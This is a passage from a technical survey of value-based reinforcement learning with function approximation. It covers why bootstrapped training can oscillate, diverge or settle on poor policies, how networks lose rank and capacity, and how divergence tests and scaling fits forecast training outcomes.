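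Gordon later proved that SARSA's weights stay within a bounded region. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, point out that this result gives little insight into how good the policies in that region are.

### No fixed point, two fixed points, or only a bad one

In 2000, De Farias and Van Roy showed that approximate value iteration, a form of fitted iteration whose targets contain the largest next value, may have no fixed point. Young and Sutton built three small problems to demonstrate other possible outcomes.

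In each problem the agent starts in state A. Going left takes it through B and D for a total reward of 0, and going right takes it through C and E for a total of 2. The problems differ only in when the rewards arrive along each path. States B and E share one weight, and C and D share another. The algorithm fits its estimates to the true values of the states the current policy visits, then picks the direction whose first state, B or C, has the higher estimate. It uses no bootstrapping or random samples.

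| True values of B, D, C, E | Estimates of B and C after going left | Estimates of B and C after going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | switches forever |
| 0, −1, 2, −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | keeps its first direction |
| 0, −1, 2, 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | always ends up going left |

In the first problem, an agent that goes left learns that D is worth 1. C shares D's weight, so it also gets an estimate of 1 and looks better than B. After the agent switches to going right, it learns that E is worth 3, which makes B look better than C. In the third problem, going left looks better under either policy, so the algorithm converges to the worse policy from any start. The estimates are exact for every state the current policy visits, but the choice goes wrong because it also depends on a state the policy never visits.

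Young and Sutton found similar behaviour in algorithms that learn gradually from samples. On the first problem, Q-learning kept switching, while two actor–critic methods settled on a random mixture of left and right, with nearly equal estimates for B and C. On the third problem, all three methods consistently converged to the worse policy. Q-learning initially tended toward the better policy but moved away from it as its estimates became more accurate.

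For Q-learning, these failures depend on bootstrapping. An agent that kept separate values for the two actions at A and trained them on complete returns would learn 0 and 2 and go right in all three problems. Complete returns would not help in the one-state example, because the two action values share a weight.

Plain REINFORCE avoids these failures because it climbs a fixed objective, the expected return, whose highest point is the best policy it can represent. It can still stop at a local optimum.

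Young and Sutton also trained small DQNs on versions of the three problems in which no two states had identical inputs. Networks with four hidden units learned good policies on all of them. With two hidden units, too few to represent every value separately, the agents kept switching between policies on the first problem. On the second, every run eventually found the better policy. On the third, 23 of 30 runs settled on the worse policy and the other 7 kept switching. Four hidden units were enough for these problems, but Young and Sutton argue that agents in complex environments will often lack the capacity to represent every value accurately.

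### Differential inclusions

With linear features, weight space divides into regions within which the greedy policy stays the same. Inside the region for policy a, the average update has the familiar form b_a − A_a θ, where the matrix A_a and the vector b_a depend on a. Each region therefore has its own target point, A_a⁻¹b_a, which may lie inside or outside the region. The average update jumps at the boundary between two regions.

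Gopalan and Thoppe handle the jumps with a differential inclusion, which generalizes a differential equation by allowing several directions of motion at one point. On a boundary, it allows every weighted average of the directions in the neighbouring regions. In the one-state example, the allowed speeds at w = 1 run from −0.9 to 0.9. This range includes 0, so w can rest at 1, although the ordinary differential equation has no resting point there. When the updates on both sides of a boundary point toward it, the weights slide along the boundary until the two directions cancel. Gopalan and Thoppe call such a resting point a sliding-mode attractor, and in practice it appears as a policy that never stops switching.

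They prove that Q-learning and SARSA with ε-greedy exploration and shrinking steps end up in a set, such as a single resting point, that solutions of the inclusion never leave and that can't be split into smaller separate pieces. Unless every A_a is positive definite, the theorem covers only runs in which the weights stay bounded. This condition holds for SARSA, where each A_a comes from on-policy data, but it can fail for Q-learning. The proof also assumes that the learner draws states from the long-run distribution of the current policy, an idealized substitute for a replay memory.

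Gopalan and Thoppe's main example has two states, two actions and two weights, and its features can represent the optimal Q-values exactly. They ran a linear version of DQN three times from the same weights, whose greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to the optimal values, one converged to a worse policy, and one ended up switching between two suboptimal policies. The differential inclusion has a stable resting point for each of these outcomes. It also has a fourth resting point, which is unstable, so random noise eventually pushes the weights away from it. Exact features, an optimal starting policy and unlimited data therefore do not determine which policy the agent learns.

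In a second example, Q-learning always converges to the worst of the four deterministic policies. The published rewards and transition probabilities imply values of −4.36 and −1.86 for the two states under this policy, compared with −0.34 and 0.72 under the best one. When learning settles, the agent estimates the better action in the first state at −4.6 and the action it prefers at −3.8. Taking the better action once and then returning to the bad policy would have a value of −2.7. But the agent takes that action on only 5% of its visits to the state, so the estimate mostly reflects weights fitted to other data.

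When Q-learning uses a table instead of features, the same method gives a new proof that it converges to the optimal values. The largest error in the table is a Lyapunov function, and it falls at a rate of at least (1 − γ) times the smallest share of training that any state–action pair receives.

### Softer policies

Both Gordon's example and the one-state example involve a policy that jumps when two estimates cross. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that SARSA with linear features converges if the policy changes smoothly enough with the weights. In the proof from a corrected version of the paper, on-policy data pull the weights toward a fixed point at a rate of at least c. Changes in the policy disturb this pull by at most λ, which is proportional to the policy's sensitivity to the weights. The distance to the fixed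 point shrinks whenever λ is below c.

A smooth policy must respond less to the estimates, so this guarantee may cover only policies that are far from greedy. Convergence also doesn't remove the error. In the one-state example, any smooth policy that takes both actions equally often when their estimates are equal has a fixed point at w = 1, where both estimates are still too high by 1.

Melo and colleagues gave a condition for Q-learning to converge when the data come from a fixed policy. They describe it as quite restrictive. For instance, if all actions have features of equal length, it can hold only for γ below 0.71.

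### Bounded weights

In 2024 Sean Meyn proved a weaker property under much milder assumptions. The weights in linear Q-learning stay bounded with probability one if the agent collects data with a suitably softened greedy policy. With probability ε the agent explores at random. Otherwise it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(κQ(s, a)), where κ controls how strongly it favours high estimates. Once the weight vector is longer than 1, κ is inversely proportional to the vector's length. Doubling large weights therefore doubles the Q-values and halves κ, which leaves the policy unchanged.

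Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, added a rate. With steps that shrink as α/(t + t₀), they showed that after enough updates

E‖w_t‖² ≤ B₁‖w₀‖² / (t + t₀)^(B₂α) + B₃,

where the constants B₁, B₂ and B₃ depend on the problem. The result requires a small ε and a large base value of κ. These settings keep the behaviour close to the greedy policy that Q-learning's targets assume, so the training is nearly on-policy when the weights are large. The paper's title is broader than its theorem, which does not cover the divergence on Baird's star, where a fixed policy collects the data.

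The first term of the bound goes to 0, so the influence of the starting weights disappears. The constant B₃ remains and limits the size of the weights, but it cannot be used to predict whether or where they will settle, or how good the resulting policy will be. All three runs of Gopalan and Thoppe's main example stayed bounded, including the one that never stopped switching. For tabular Q-learning, by contrast, Liu and colleagues bound the distance to the optimal values, and that bound goes to 0.

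A follow-up, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, shows where the leftover constant comes from. Let z be a measure of the weights' size and T the current step size. The analysis leads to an inequality of the form

E[next z] ≤ (1 − cT)z + ξT.

The term cTz pulls z down and ξT pushes it up, so the inequality forces z to fall only when z is above ξ/c, however small the steps become. Proofs of convergence to a single point usually have an error proportional to T² instead of ξT, which becomes negligible relative to the pull as the steps shrink. The inequality alone would still allow rare, ever-larger jumps, so the proof also limits how much z can change in one step, a condition that linear Q-learning meets. The proof establishes convergence to a bounded set with probability one and gives a rate. Liu and colleagues write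 that boundedness is usually the best one can hope for without strong assumptions on the problem.

One such assumption restricts the features. In *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, Wang (2026) uses one map to turn the weights into Q-values and another to turn the Bellman targets back into weights. Neither map can increase the largest difference between two functions, so the full cycle contracts by γ, as the Bellman update does, and has exactly one fixed point, even with infinitely many weights. Wang's algorithms converge to this fixed point, and their error after n observations falls roughly as 1/√n.

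However, the data in Wang's setting come from a fixed behaviour policy, and the second map depends on how often that policy visits each state and action. If the policy changed with the estimates, the fixed point would move too. Young and Sutton's shared weights are a simple case of such averaging, and with fixed data and γ below 1 they also have a single fixed point. That fixed point can still lead to a bad choice. If the third problem's data come equally from both paths and γ is close to 1, the estimates at the fixed point are about 2 for B and about 0 for C, so the agent still goes left. Wang's guarantee bounds the distance between the fixed point and the optimal Q-values only in terms of the representation's error, which is large here.

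### Policy churn in deep agents

Deep agents also change their greedy policies rapidly. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured the fraction of states in which the greedy action differs between two successive policies, using states the agent encountered during training. In typical value-based agents on Atari, a single update changed the greedy action in roughly 10% of states.

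This is far more change than learning a new policy requires. A process that went straight from the initial policy to the final one would change each state's action at most once, so the fractions of states changed at each update would add up to at most 1 over training. At 10% per update, the sum reaches 1 after ten updates, and a training run can include more than a million.

Churn can be high even when the values change little. In the one-state example with a step size of 0.1, each estimate moves by less than 0.1 per average update, but the greedy action changes every time because the two estimates are nearly equal. Nearly equal values are probably common on Atari too, since a single joystick movement often makes little difference to the score. Switching actions in such states has little effect on the score. Schaul and colleagues suggested that churn might even help, by making the agent try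 more actions than its deliberate random exploration does.

In 2024, Hongyao Tang and Glen Berseth described how churn can also cause more churn, which they called a chain effect. An update on one batch of transitions changes the network's estimates in states outside the batch. Some of those states then get a new greedy action, which alters the targets of later updates and the data the agent collects. Those updates cause further unintended changes. Tang and Berseth found that penalizing changes to the network's outputs for a separate batch of states reduced churn and improved learning in several kinds of agent. This suggests that at least some of the churn is harmful, even if it also helps exploration.

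## What features a network learns when it is trained on its own predictions

A network's features are the outputs of its last hidden layer, which the final layer combines into value estimates. How much an update at one state changes the estimates at others depends on these features. The linear examples used fixed features, but a deep network learns its own, and with bootstrapping it learns them from targets it computes itself.

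Le Lan and colleagues derived the features that a network learns from its own predictions in a simplified setting. Each state has its own d adjustable features, and a final linear layer predicts many value functions at once. In the main case there is one reward function per state, which equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Training covers all states equally, and the final layer always converges before the features change.

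With a single feature φ, each average update turns φ toward Pφ, the feature's expected value one step later. φ stops turning when Pφ is a multiple of φ, which means φ is an eigenvector of P. With d features, the turning stops when each feature's expected next value is a linear combination of the current features, which means the features span an invariant subspace of P. P can have many invariant subspaces, but if it has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, only the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues can be stable. The theorem shows that small disturbances push the features away from all the other invariant subspaces, but it does not prove that learning reaches this one.

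Regression on complete returns has a fixed loss and generally learns different features from temporal-difference learning. It finds the top d left singular vectors of (I − γP)⁻¹, the matrix that holds all the value functions. No other d features can fit that matrix with a smaller squared error.

TD and regression learn different features in the two-state chain. Suppose the chain never ends, training samples both states equally, and γ is 0.8, low enough for TD to converge with any features. After one step the agent is always in s₂, so Pφ has the same value in both states and TD learns the constant feature (1, 1). A reward of 1 in s₁ gives the values (1, 0), and a reward of 1 in s₂ gives (4, 5). Regression learns (1, 1.22), the single feature that best fits both value functions. If the learner then freezes its feature and fits only the final weight, the total squared errors over the two value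 functions are as follows.

| Feature | Final weight from regression | Final weight from TD |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), learned by TD | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| (1, 1.22), learned by regression | 0.6 | 19.0 |

Each feature works better with the method that produced it, but the method used for the final weight matters far more. Le Lan and colleagues likewise found that TD had a lower error with its own features on a small navigation task when P was far from symmetric, although neither set of features was the best possible for TD.

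If P is symmetric, its eigenvectors are also its singular vectors, so the network learns the same features with or without bootstrapping. When all states are trained equally, a symmetric chain is also reversible, and TD therefore descends a true loss. In simulations with random 50-state chains and three features, each method learned its predicted subspace, and the two subspaces coincided on symmetric chains.

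On the three-state cycle, a pair of learned features never settles. One feature becomes constant, but the other keeps rotating. Its values sum to zero over the three states, and the transition matrix P shifts them one place round the cycle. The shifted pattern is never a combination of the old pattern and the constant feature, so each update rotates the feature toward a target that then rotates too. Averaged over random reward functions, the error stays the same throughout the rotation. For a single reward function, it rises and falls because the features can represent the true values exactly only twice per rotation.

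The analysis updates each state's features separately. In a neural network the states share weights, so what happens there is a matter for experiments.

### Falling effective rank

In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured how many independent directions a network's features use. They collected the features of many states and actions in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure the size of the features in each direction. Their measure, the effective rank, is the smallest number of singular values whose sum is at least 99% of the total. When it is low, the final layer has few directions in which to tell states apart.

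In DQNs trained on a fixed set of Atari games, the effective rank settled and then fell, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. Scores generally fell with it. Four times as much data did not prevent the fall. In agents that collected their own data, more gradient steps per environment step made the rank fall sooner.

Kumar and colleagues ran several controls to find the cause:

- The rank still fell when the policy stayed fixed, so policy improvement was not necessary.
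- It did not fall when the network learned from complete returns instead of bootstrapped targets.
- In a small gridworld, it still fell when a newly initialized network fitted each round of targets.

The comparison with complete returns can't by itself isolate the effect of bootstrapping. Training on complete returns also removes the moving target, because under a fixed policy those returns don't change during training. The gridworld control is more informative because each new network has no training history and is trained on only one set of labels, so its loss of rank must come from the labels.

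Their theory is less convincing as an account of damage. In one model, each round of fitted iteration weakens some directions of the targets, and the next targets inherit the loss. After k rounds the rewards have been multiplied by

M_k = I + S + S² + … + S^(k−1), with S = γPA,

where A describes the weakening. Under a technical condition on S, the singular values of M_k grow further apart over a sequence of rounds, which lowers the effective rank. But the same argument works when A is the identity and nothing is weakened. M_k then approaches (I − γP)⁻¹ and the estimates approach the true values, so a falling rank in this model can accompany correct learning.

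Raising the rank by penalizing the gap between the largest and smallest singular values had mixed effects. The penalty improved offline DQN in all 16 games tested, with a median gain of 74.5%. In agents that collected their own data, it raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the penalty treats a symptom. In 2022, Caglar Gulcehre and colleagues found that the link between rank and performance in offline learning disappeared when they varied the training settings more widely, and that bootstrapping alone could not explain the collapse in rank. Low rank is therefore worth investigating, but it is weak evidence that a run will fail.

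### Declining ability to fit new targets

A network can also lose capacity without any bootstrapping. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with labels from a second, randomly initialized network. After a fixed number of training steps, they replaced the labels with those of a new random network and continued training from the current weights. Across 30 such tasks, small networks fitted each new set of labels less and less well, while networks with about a million parameters got better at it.

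This experiment has no rewards, no policy and no targets made from the learner's own estimates. A sequence of unrelated targets is enough to cause the loss, at least when the network is small for the task.

Lyle and colleagues then tested saved copies of DQN, Rainbow and QR-DQN, which learns a distribution of returns. They trained each copy for 50,000 steps to fit random targets for states from its replay memory. In most Atari games, copies from later in training fit these targets modestly worse. This confirms that value-based agents lose some of their ability to fit new targets, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from bootstrapping, because the policy and the data also changed during training.

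Their measure of rank counts singular values above a fixed threshold, without dividing by the total. By that measure, rank declined consistently only in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. When almost every target is near zero, a network can fit them by shrinking its features toward zero, which leaves it with few usable features when a reward finally appears.

To prevent this, Lyle and colleagues added extra outputs to the network and penalized the distance between these outputs and scaled copies of their initial values. A double DQN that had never scored in Montezuma's Revenge then began to score, with no change to its exploration method. The penalty improved Rainbow on average over 57 games but slowed it in some, including Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the slowdown. Giving the final layer a set of fixed random features did not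 help, so the benefit came from how the penalty changed learning in the earlier layers.

Policy networks can lose capacity too. In 2024, Skander Moalla and colleagues reported that PPO agents lost feature rank and capacity, including in the policy network, which is not trained to fit its own predictions.

### Early data and periodic resets

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn too much from their first experiences. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. One agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then resumed normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

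An agent that starts badly also collects worse data, so a second experiment tested whether the data or the network caused the poor performance. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new agent with the same settings, starting from the first agent's stored transitions, improved rapidly and approached the best possible score. The first agent's data were therefore good enough, and its network had failed to learn from them.

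Nikishin and colleagues therefore tried periodically reinitializing some or all of the network while keeping the replay memory. They tested this with SPR, a data-efficient Atari agent built on Rainbow, and with SAC and DrQ, which learns continuous control from images. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, with the best settings for each method.

| Agent | Without resets | With resets |
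|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated control | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated control | 569 | 762 |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two. The gain grew with the number of updates per environment step and exceeded 100% for SAC at 32 updates. Also clearing the replay memory did a lot of harm, while resetting the optimizer made almost no difference.

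Bootstrapping does not seem to be the main cause, because resets helped more with longer returns, which rely less on it. SPR gained nothing from resets with three-step targets but up to 40% with 20-step targets. Nikishin and colleagues attribute this to the greater noise in long returns, which makes it easier to overfit early data.

A reset removes every kind of damage at once. In one DrQ run the value estimates had diverged, and in another they had collapsed even though about 2% of the stored trajectories reached the goal. Resets fixed both. In 2024, Marcel Hussing and colleagues re-examined training with very many updates per transition and found that the value estimates diverged early. Scaling the features to unit length let agents learn without resets. The failure after heavy early training is therefore well established, but overfitting explains only part of it.

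### Interference between states

Low rank makes states look alike to the final layer, but value networks can also have the opposite problem, in which an update at one state barely helps at its neighbours. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured this with the product

∇V(s)ᵀ∇V(s′),

which they call function interference. It gives the change in the estimate at s′ when an update raises the estimate at s, per unit of step size and error. In a table it is 0 for any two different states. In the first two-feature example it is 1, so an update at s raises both estimates equally.

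On three Atari games, Bengio and colleagues updated a network on one state and measured the change in TD loss at states up to 30 steps before and after it. When the network learned from an expert agent's returns or value estimates, one update usually reduced the loss at states within about ten steps. With Q-learning, the effect on neighbouring states was more than ten times smaller and faded faster. With some optimizers, the update slightly increased the loss at those states.

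The likely reason is that bootstrapped errors can change sign between neighbouring states. Suppose there are no rewards, γ is 1, and the estimates along a path are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Every estimate is 1 below its target, so an update that raises them all helps everywhere. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large, but half the estimates are below their targets and half are above, so the same update helps half the states and harms the rest.

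Bengio and colleagues varied the amount of bootstrapping by training networks with TD(λ) on a fixed policy. As λ rose toward 1, the gradients at neighbouring states pointed in more similar directions. The comparison uses only the angle between gradients, so differences in their size can't explain the result.

The evidence on generalization to new situations is less clear. In a task where agents uncovered parts of an image and then classified it, value-based agents with more interference had a smaller gap between training and test performance. In ordinary image classifiers, more interference accompanied a larger gap (correlation above 0.9). But ordinary regression resembled TD in this respect, so part of the contrast comes from predicting numbers instead of classes.

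*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also found that networks trained with TD update almost like a lookup table, whereas in networks trained with policy gradients, an update at one state has a larger effect on the policy at others. It attributes this to TD first fitting the parts of the value function that vary sharply between states. The table in the three-state cycle behaved similarly, since differences between the states' errors shrank much faster than the shared error. The smoother features in the analysis by Le Lan and colleagues are consistent with this, because that analysis describes where features can settle after long training on many reward functions.

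### Momentum from outdated targets

Most deep agents train with momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. With a typical decay of 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still has 35% of the weight of the newest. *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2021) calls these older gradients "doubly stale" under TD, because both the estimate and its target have changed since the learner computed the gradient.

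Changes in the estimate and the target can partly cancel. In the first two-feature example, the target rises almost as much as the estimate, so a remembered TD error stays nearly correct, whereas it would go out of date faster with a fixed target. Whether bootstrapping makes old gradients less accurate depends on how the two states share weights and on the other updates in between.

The correction estimates what each old gradient would be at the current weights. For a transition from s to s′, a change Δθ in the weights changes the TD error by approximately

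(γ∇V(s′) − ∇V(s))ᵀΔθ,

and the algorithm adjusts the stored average accordingly. The full version needs a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. For a large Atari network, Bengio and colleagues kept only its diagonal.

The experiments compared this correction with an ideal version that recomputed all recent gradients after every step. In supervised learning, even the ideal version offered little or no benefit. In TD, the correction reduced the error in evaluating a fixed policy on Mountain Car and Ms. Pac-Man. When each feature responded only to a small region of states, the targets drifted little and the correction made almost no difference. Widening those regions increased both the drift and the benefit.

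When agents had to improve their policies, the correction reduced the drift by a factor of two to three but brought little or no gain. Stale momentum is therefore a measurable effect of bootstrapping, though probably a minor limit on how well agents play.

### Normalization, larger networks and classification losses

Later architectures have reduced the need for resets. In 2025, Hojoon Lee and colleagues introduced SimbaV2, which keeps the sizes of weights and features fixed and learns a distribution of returns. Its performance improved with larger networks and more computation across many simulated control tasks. That year, Daniel Palenicek and colleagues combined batch normalization with weight normalization, which let them increase the number of updates per transition without resets. Both agents combine several changes, and the main evidence for them is their scores. These results show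 that resets are not always necessary, but they do not show that rank or capacity stays constant.

Making the network larger has mixed results on its own. Larger networks kept their capacity in the digit experiment, but among the ordinary Q-learning agents on Atari, they produced impossible values more often. In 2024, Clare Lyle and colleagues traced lost capacity to several separate causes, including growing weights and shifts in the inputs to hidden units. They found that layer normalization and weight decay worked better together than either alone.

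A classification loss divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the network to predict a probability for each. In 2024, Jesse Farebrother and colleagues found that replacing squared error with such a loss improved value-based agents and helped larger networks. The classification loss also preserved more capacity in a supervised test with steadily growing targets. But in the 2022 experiments, Rainbow lost capacity and SPR benefited from resets even though both already used a classification loss.

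## Forecasting a training run: divergence tests and scaling fits

A fixed loss surface would help a forecaster in three ways, all of which roughly hold in ordinary regression. The loss would rank any two settings of the weights, even from different runs. A falling loss would show that training was making progress. And if the loss had a lower limit, training with small enough steps would settle where the surface is flat, usually at or near a minimum.

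Value-based training weakens all three. With a fixed policy and fixed data, a researcher can still rank two networks by measuring each against its own targets, but the estimate that minimizes this measure can be wrong, as in the split-state example. The logged loss can fall because the targets changed. Training may also have no minimum to reach, because it can settle at any of several fixed points or keep switching between policies.

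The alternative is to forecast the outcome directly. The evidence needed depends on whether the forecast is about the value estimates staying bounded, the average reward the agent will earn, or the particular policy and values it will learn.

### The training loss as a gauge

An agent that has never received a reward and estimates every value at 0 has a TD loss of 0. When it first reaches a reward of 1, the TD error on that transition is 1. The loss therefore rises just as the agent gets the information it needs to improve its policy.

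The loss can also fall while the estimates get worse. On the two-state chain with a second weight, the estimates grow away from their true values of 0 as the frozen-target loss falls from 17 to about 12.5, even with the targets recomputed each time. The TD errors start at +8 and −2 and end near +5 and −5. They measure how consistent the two estimates are with each other, which can improve even as the estimates move further from their true values.

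Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, examined this problem in general. Let Δ(s, a) be the value error, the estimate minus the true value under the policy being evaluated. The Bellman error, taken here as the estimate minus its expected target, is then

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)].

When neighbouring estimates err in the same direction, most of their error cancels in the Bellman error, as on Baird's star. If γ = 0.99 and every estimate is too high by 1, each Bellman error is only 0.01 in size. Suppose instead that each estimate is off by +1 or −1 at random in a deterministic environment. The Bellman error is then 0.01 in size when an estimate and its successor err in the same direction and 1.99 when they err in opposite directions, so its average size is 1. Both sets of estimates are equally inaccurate, but their average Bellman errors differ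 in size by a factor of 100.

These cases are near the two ends of a general range. If the absolute Bellman error averages 1 over the states and actions the policy visits, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

Even the value error imperfectly predicts how well an agent will act. Adding 100 to the value of every action doesn't change which one the agent prefers, but random errors of 1 can reverse the choice between two actions whose values differ by less than 2.

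When transitions are missing from the dataset, the Bellman error no longer sets even an upper limit on the value error. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, all true values are 0, and the dataset holds a single transition, from s₀ to s₁ with no reward. Estimates of 99 at s₀ and 100 at s₁ give a Bellman error of 0, because 0.99 × 100 = 99, and the dataset has no transition out of s₁ to correct them.

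Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robot tasks whose deterministic dynamics avoid the double-sampling problem. They evaluated a fixed expert policy using data from that policy or from noisier versions of it. Residual gradient minimized the Bellman error directly, while fitted Q-evaluation trained toward a delayed target. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error and the absolute error in the value estimates as a fraction of the average true value.

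| Task and noise in the data | Residual gradient: Bellman error | Residual gradient: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, none | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
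| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On all 25 off-policy datasets, fitted Q-evaluation had the higher Bellman error but the lower value error, so choosing between the two methods by Bellman error would have meant picking the less accurate one every time. The loss that fitted Q-evaluation minimizes was no better an indicator of accuracy.

The Bellman error is more useful for comparing runs of the same method. With on-policy data, it correlated strongly with the value error among networks trained by the same algorithm, probably because those networks tend to be biased in similar ways. It can't rank different methods, and with off-policy data it may be close to meaningless.

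### A divergence test for offline Q-learning

An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset and collects no new experience. This removes one source of change and makes stability easier to forecast. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, derived a test from the kernel

k(x, x′) = ∇Q(x)ᵀ∇Q(x′),

where x and x′ are state–action pairs. This is the same product that measured interference between states. For each transition i, let xᵢ be the state and action in the data, and let xᵢ* be the next state together with its greedy action. The test uses a matrix K with entries

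Kᵢⱼ = γk(xᵢ*, xⱼ) − k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term measures how far an update at transition j moves the target for transition i, and the second measures how far it moves the estimate. If the steps are small and the greedy actions stay the same, each update multiplies the vector of TD errors by I + αK. The errors grow if any eigenvalue of K has a positive real part. Yue and colleagues call this growth self-excitation.

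For the two-state chain with features 1 and 2 and γ = 0.9, K has rows (0.8, 1.6) and (−0.2, −0.4) and eigenvalues 0.4 and 0. The test predicts divergence because one eigenvalue is positive. With a step size of 0.1 and equal sampling, the errors grow by 2% per update, the same rate as the weight. For other discounts, the first eigenvalue is 6γ − 5, which becomes positive above the threshold of γ = 5/6.

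In a neural network, the kernel changes during training. Yue and colleagues found on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, that the greedy actions and the relative sizes of the kernel's entries settled after a certain point, even though the networks were of ordinary width. They do not know why. Once the actions and relative sizes have settled, a single eigenvalue describes the rest of the run.

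They first varied the discount and counted a run as divergent if its estimates passed one million. They report that a positive eigenvalue perfectly indicated divergence. Within a run, the estimates stayed stable until the eigenvalue rose, and then the two increased together. A low eigenvalue early in training is therefore weak evidence that a run will stay stable. With batch normalization, for instance, the eigenvalue began fairly low but rose later, and the value estimates oscillated.

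Other changes to the network also support the test. Layer normalization and weight normalization lowered the eigenvalue and restrained divergence, while weight decay and dropout did neither. Yue and colleagues attribute the large eigenvalues to how networks extrapolate. In a two-dimensional demonstration without normalization, a small change to the output at one point changed the output at a distant point about 4.5 times as much. With layer normalization, the effect was greatest at the updated point and faded with distance. Distant points matter because the greedy actions in diverging runs moved to the edge of the allowed range.

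The theory also predicts how fast the estimates grow. In a two-layer network with negligible biases, doubling every weight multiplies both the outputs and the kernel by 4. The growth rate of the errors is then proportional to their size, so their inverse falls in a straight line and reaches 0 at a definite step. In one run with plain gradient steps, Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500:

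1/‖u‖ ≈ 0.87 − 0.00144t,

where ‖u‖ is the size of the TD errors at step t. The line reaches 0 at about step 605, and the network did fail there, with outputs and weights that were no longer valid numbers. On the fitted line, the errors grow only from about 4.5 to 6.7 during the 50 steps used for the fit, so this was a real forecast of a sudden failure. But the errors were already growing, and the forecast extended only 105 steps. It confirms the predicted shape of the growth, but it does not show that the kernel alone could have dated the failure in advance.

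The forecast is different with the Adam optimizer, where the size of the weights grows linearly with time and the estimates of a network with L layers grow as t^L. The experiments with three-layer networks showed the expected cubic growth. This growth is unbounded, but the estimates stay finite at any finite time, which fits the absence of numerical overflow in the Atari runs.

The derivation assumes very small steps, a fixed dataset and targets computed from the current network rather than a delayed copy. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that it does not extend to agents that collect their own data, because new transitions disturb the kernel. They also showed that SAC with layer normalization learned two online tasks as well without a slowly averaged target network as with one, which supports layer normalization as a remedy but doesn't test the forecast.

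A stable reading also doesn't guarantee sensible values. At the start of the two-weight example, the eigenvalues of K are about −0.5 and −19, so the test correctly predicts that the TD errors will shrink. However, the estimates more than double before they decline.

### Forecasting the data a run needs

An agent can be stable and still learn slowly or badly, so a separate line of work forecasts performance. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, asked how much experience an agent needs to reach a chosen average return. Their main variable is σ, the number of gradient updates per new transition. They studied 12 simulated control tasks from three benchmarks, using a different algorithm for each benchmark, and fitted the curve

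D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α.

D_min is the amount of data the agent would need even with unlimited updates. On the four OpenAI Gym tasks, the fitted curve gives a data requirement of 3.6 times D_min at one update per transition and 1.6 times D_min at eight, a 55% reduction. By the same fits, total computation rises by only about 80%, because the agent needs fewer transitions and the best batch size is about half as large.

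The curve holds only if the batch size and learning rate change with σ. Rybkin and colleagues found that both should fall as σ rises. They attribute this to overfitting, which smaller batches reduce, and to the loss of capacity that comes with many large updates. Settings tuned at a single value of σ gave worse results at other values, especially large ones.

On the Gym tasks, they fitted batch sizes and learning rates at one to eight updates per transition and extrapolated the fits to 0.5 and 16, a factor of two beyond each end. They also predicted data and computation for values of σ left out of the fit. On all three benchmarks, they predicted the best σ for the two largest budgets from smaller ones. They show the quality of these extrapolations in plots but don't report a numerical error, so it is hard to judge how well the results support the word "predictably" in the title.

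The way the data were prepared also limits what the fits can predict. Rybkin and colleagues averaged the returns over random seeds and then replaced each learning curve with the closest one that never falls. A run that reaches the target return and later collapses therefore still counts as reaching it. They also fix the target return and predict the resources needed to reach it, because they consider return too irregular to extrapolate directly.

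Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added the size of the network. They used hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 units, one to eight updates per transition, and batches of 4 to 4,096 transitions. Their curve has one more term, where N is the model size:

D(σ, N) = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β.

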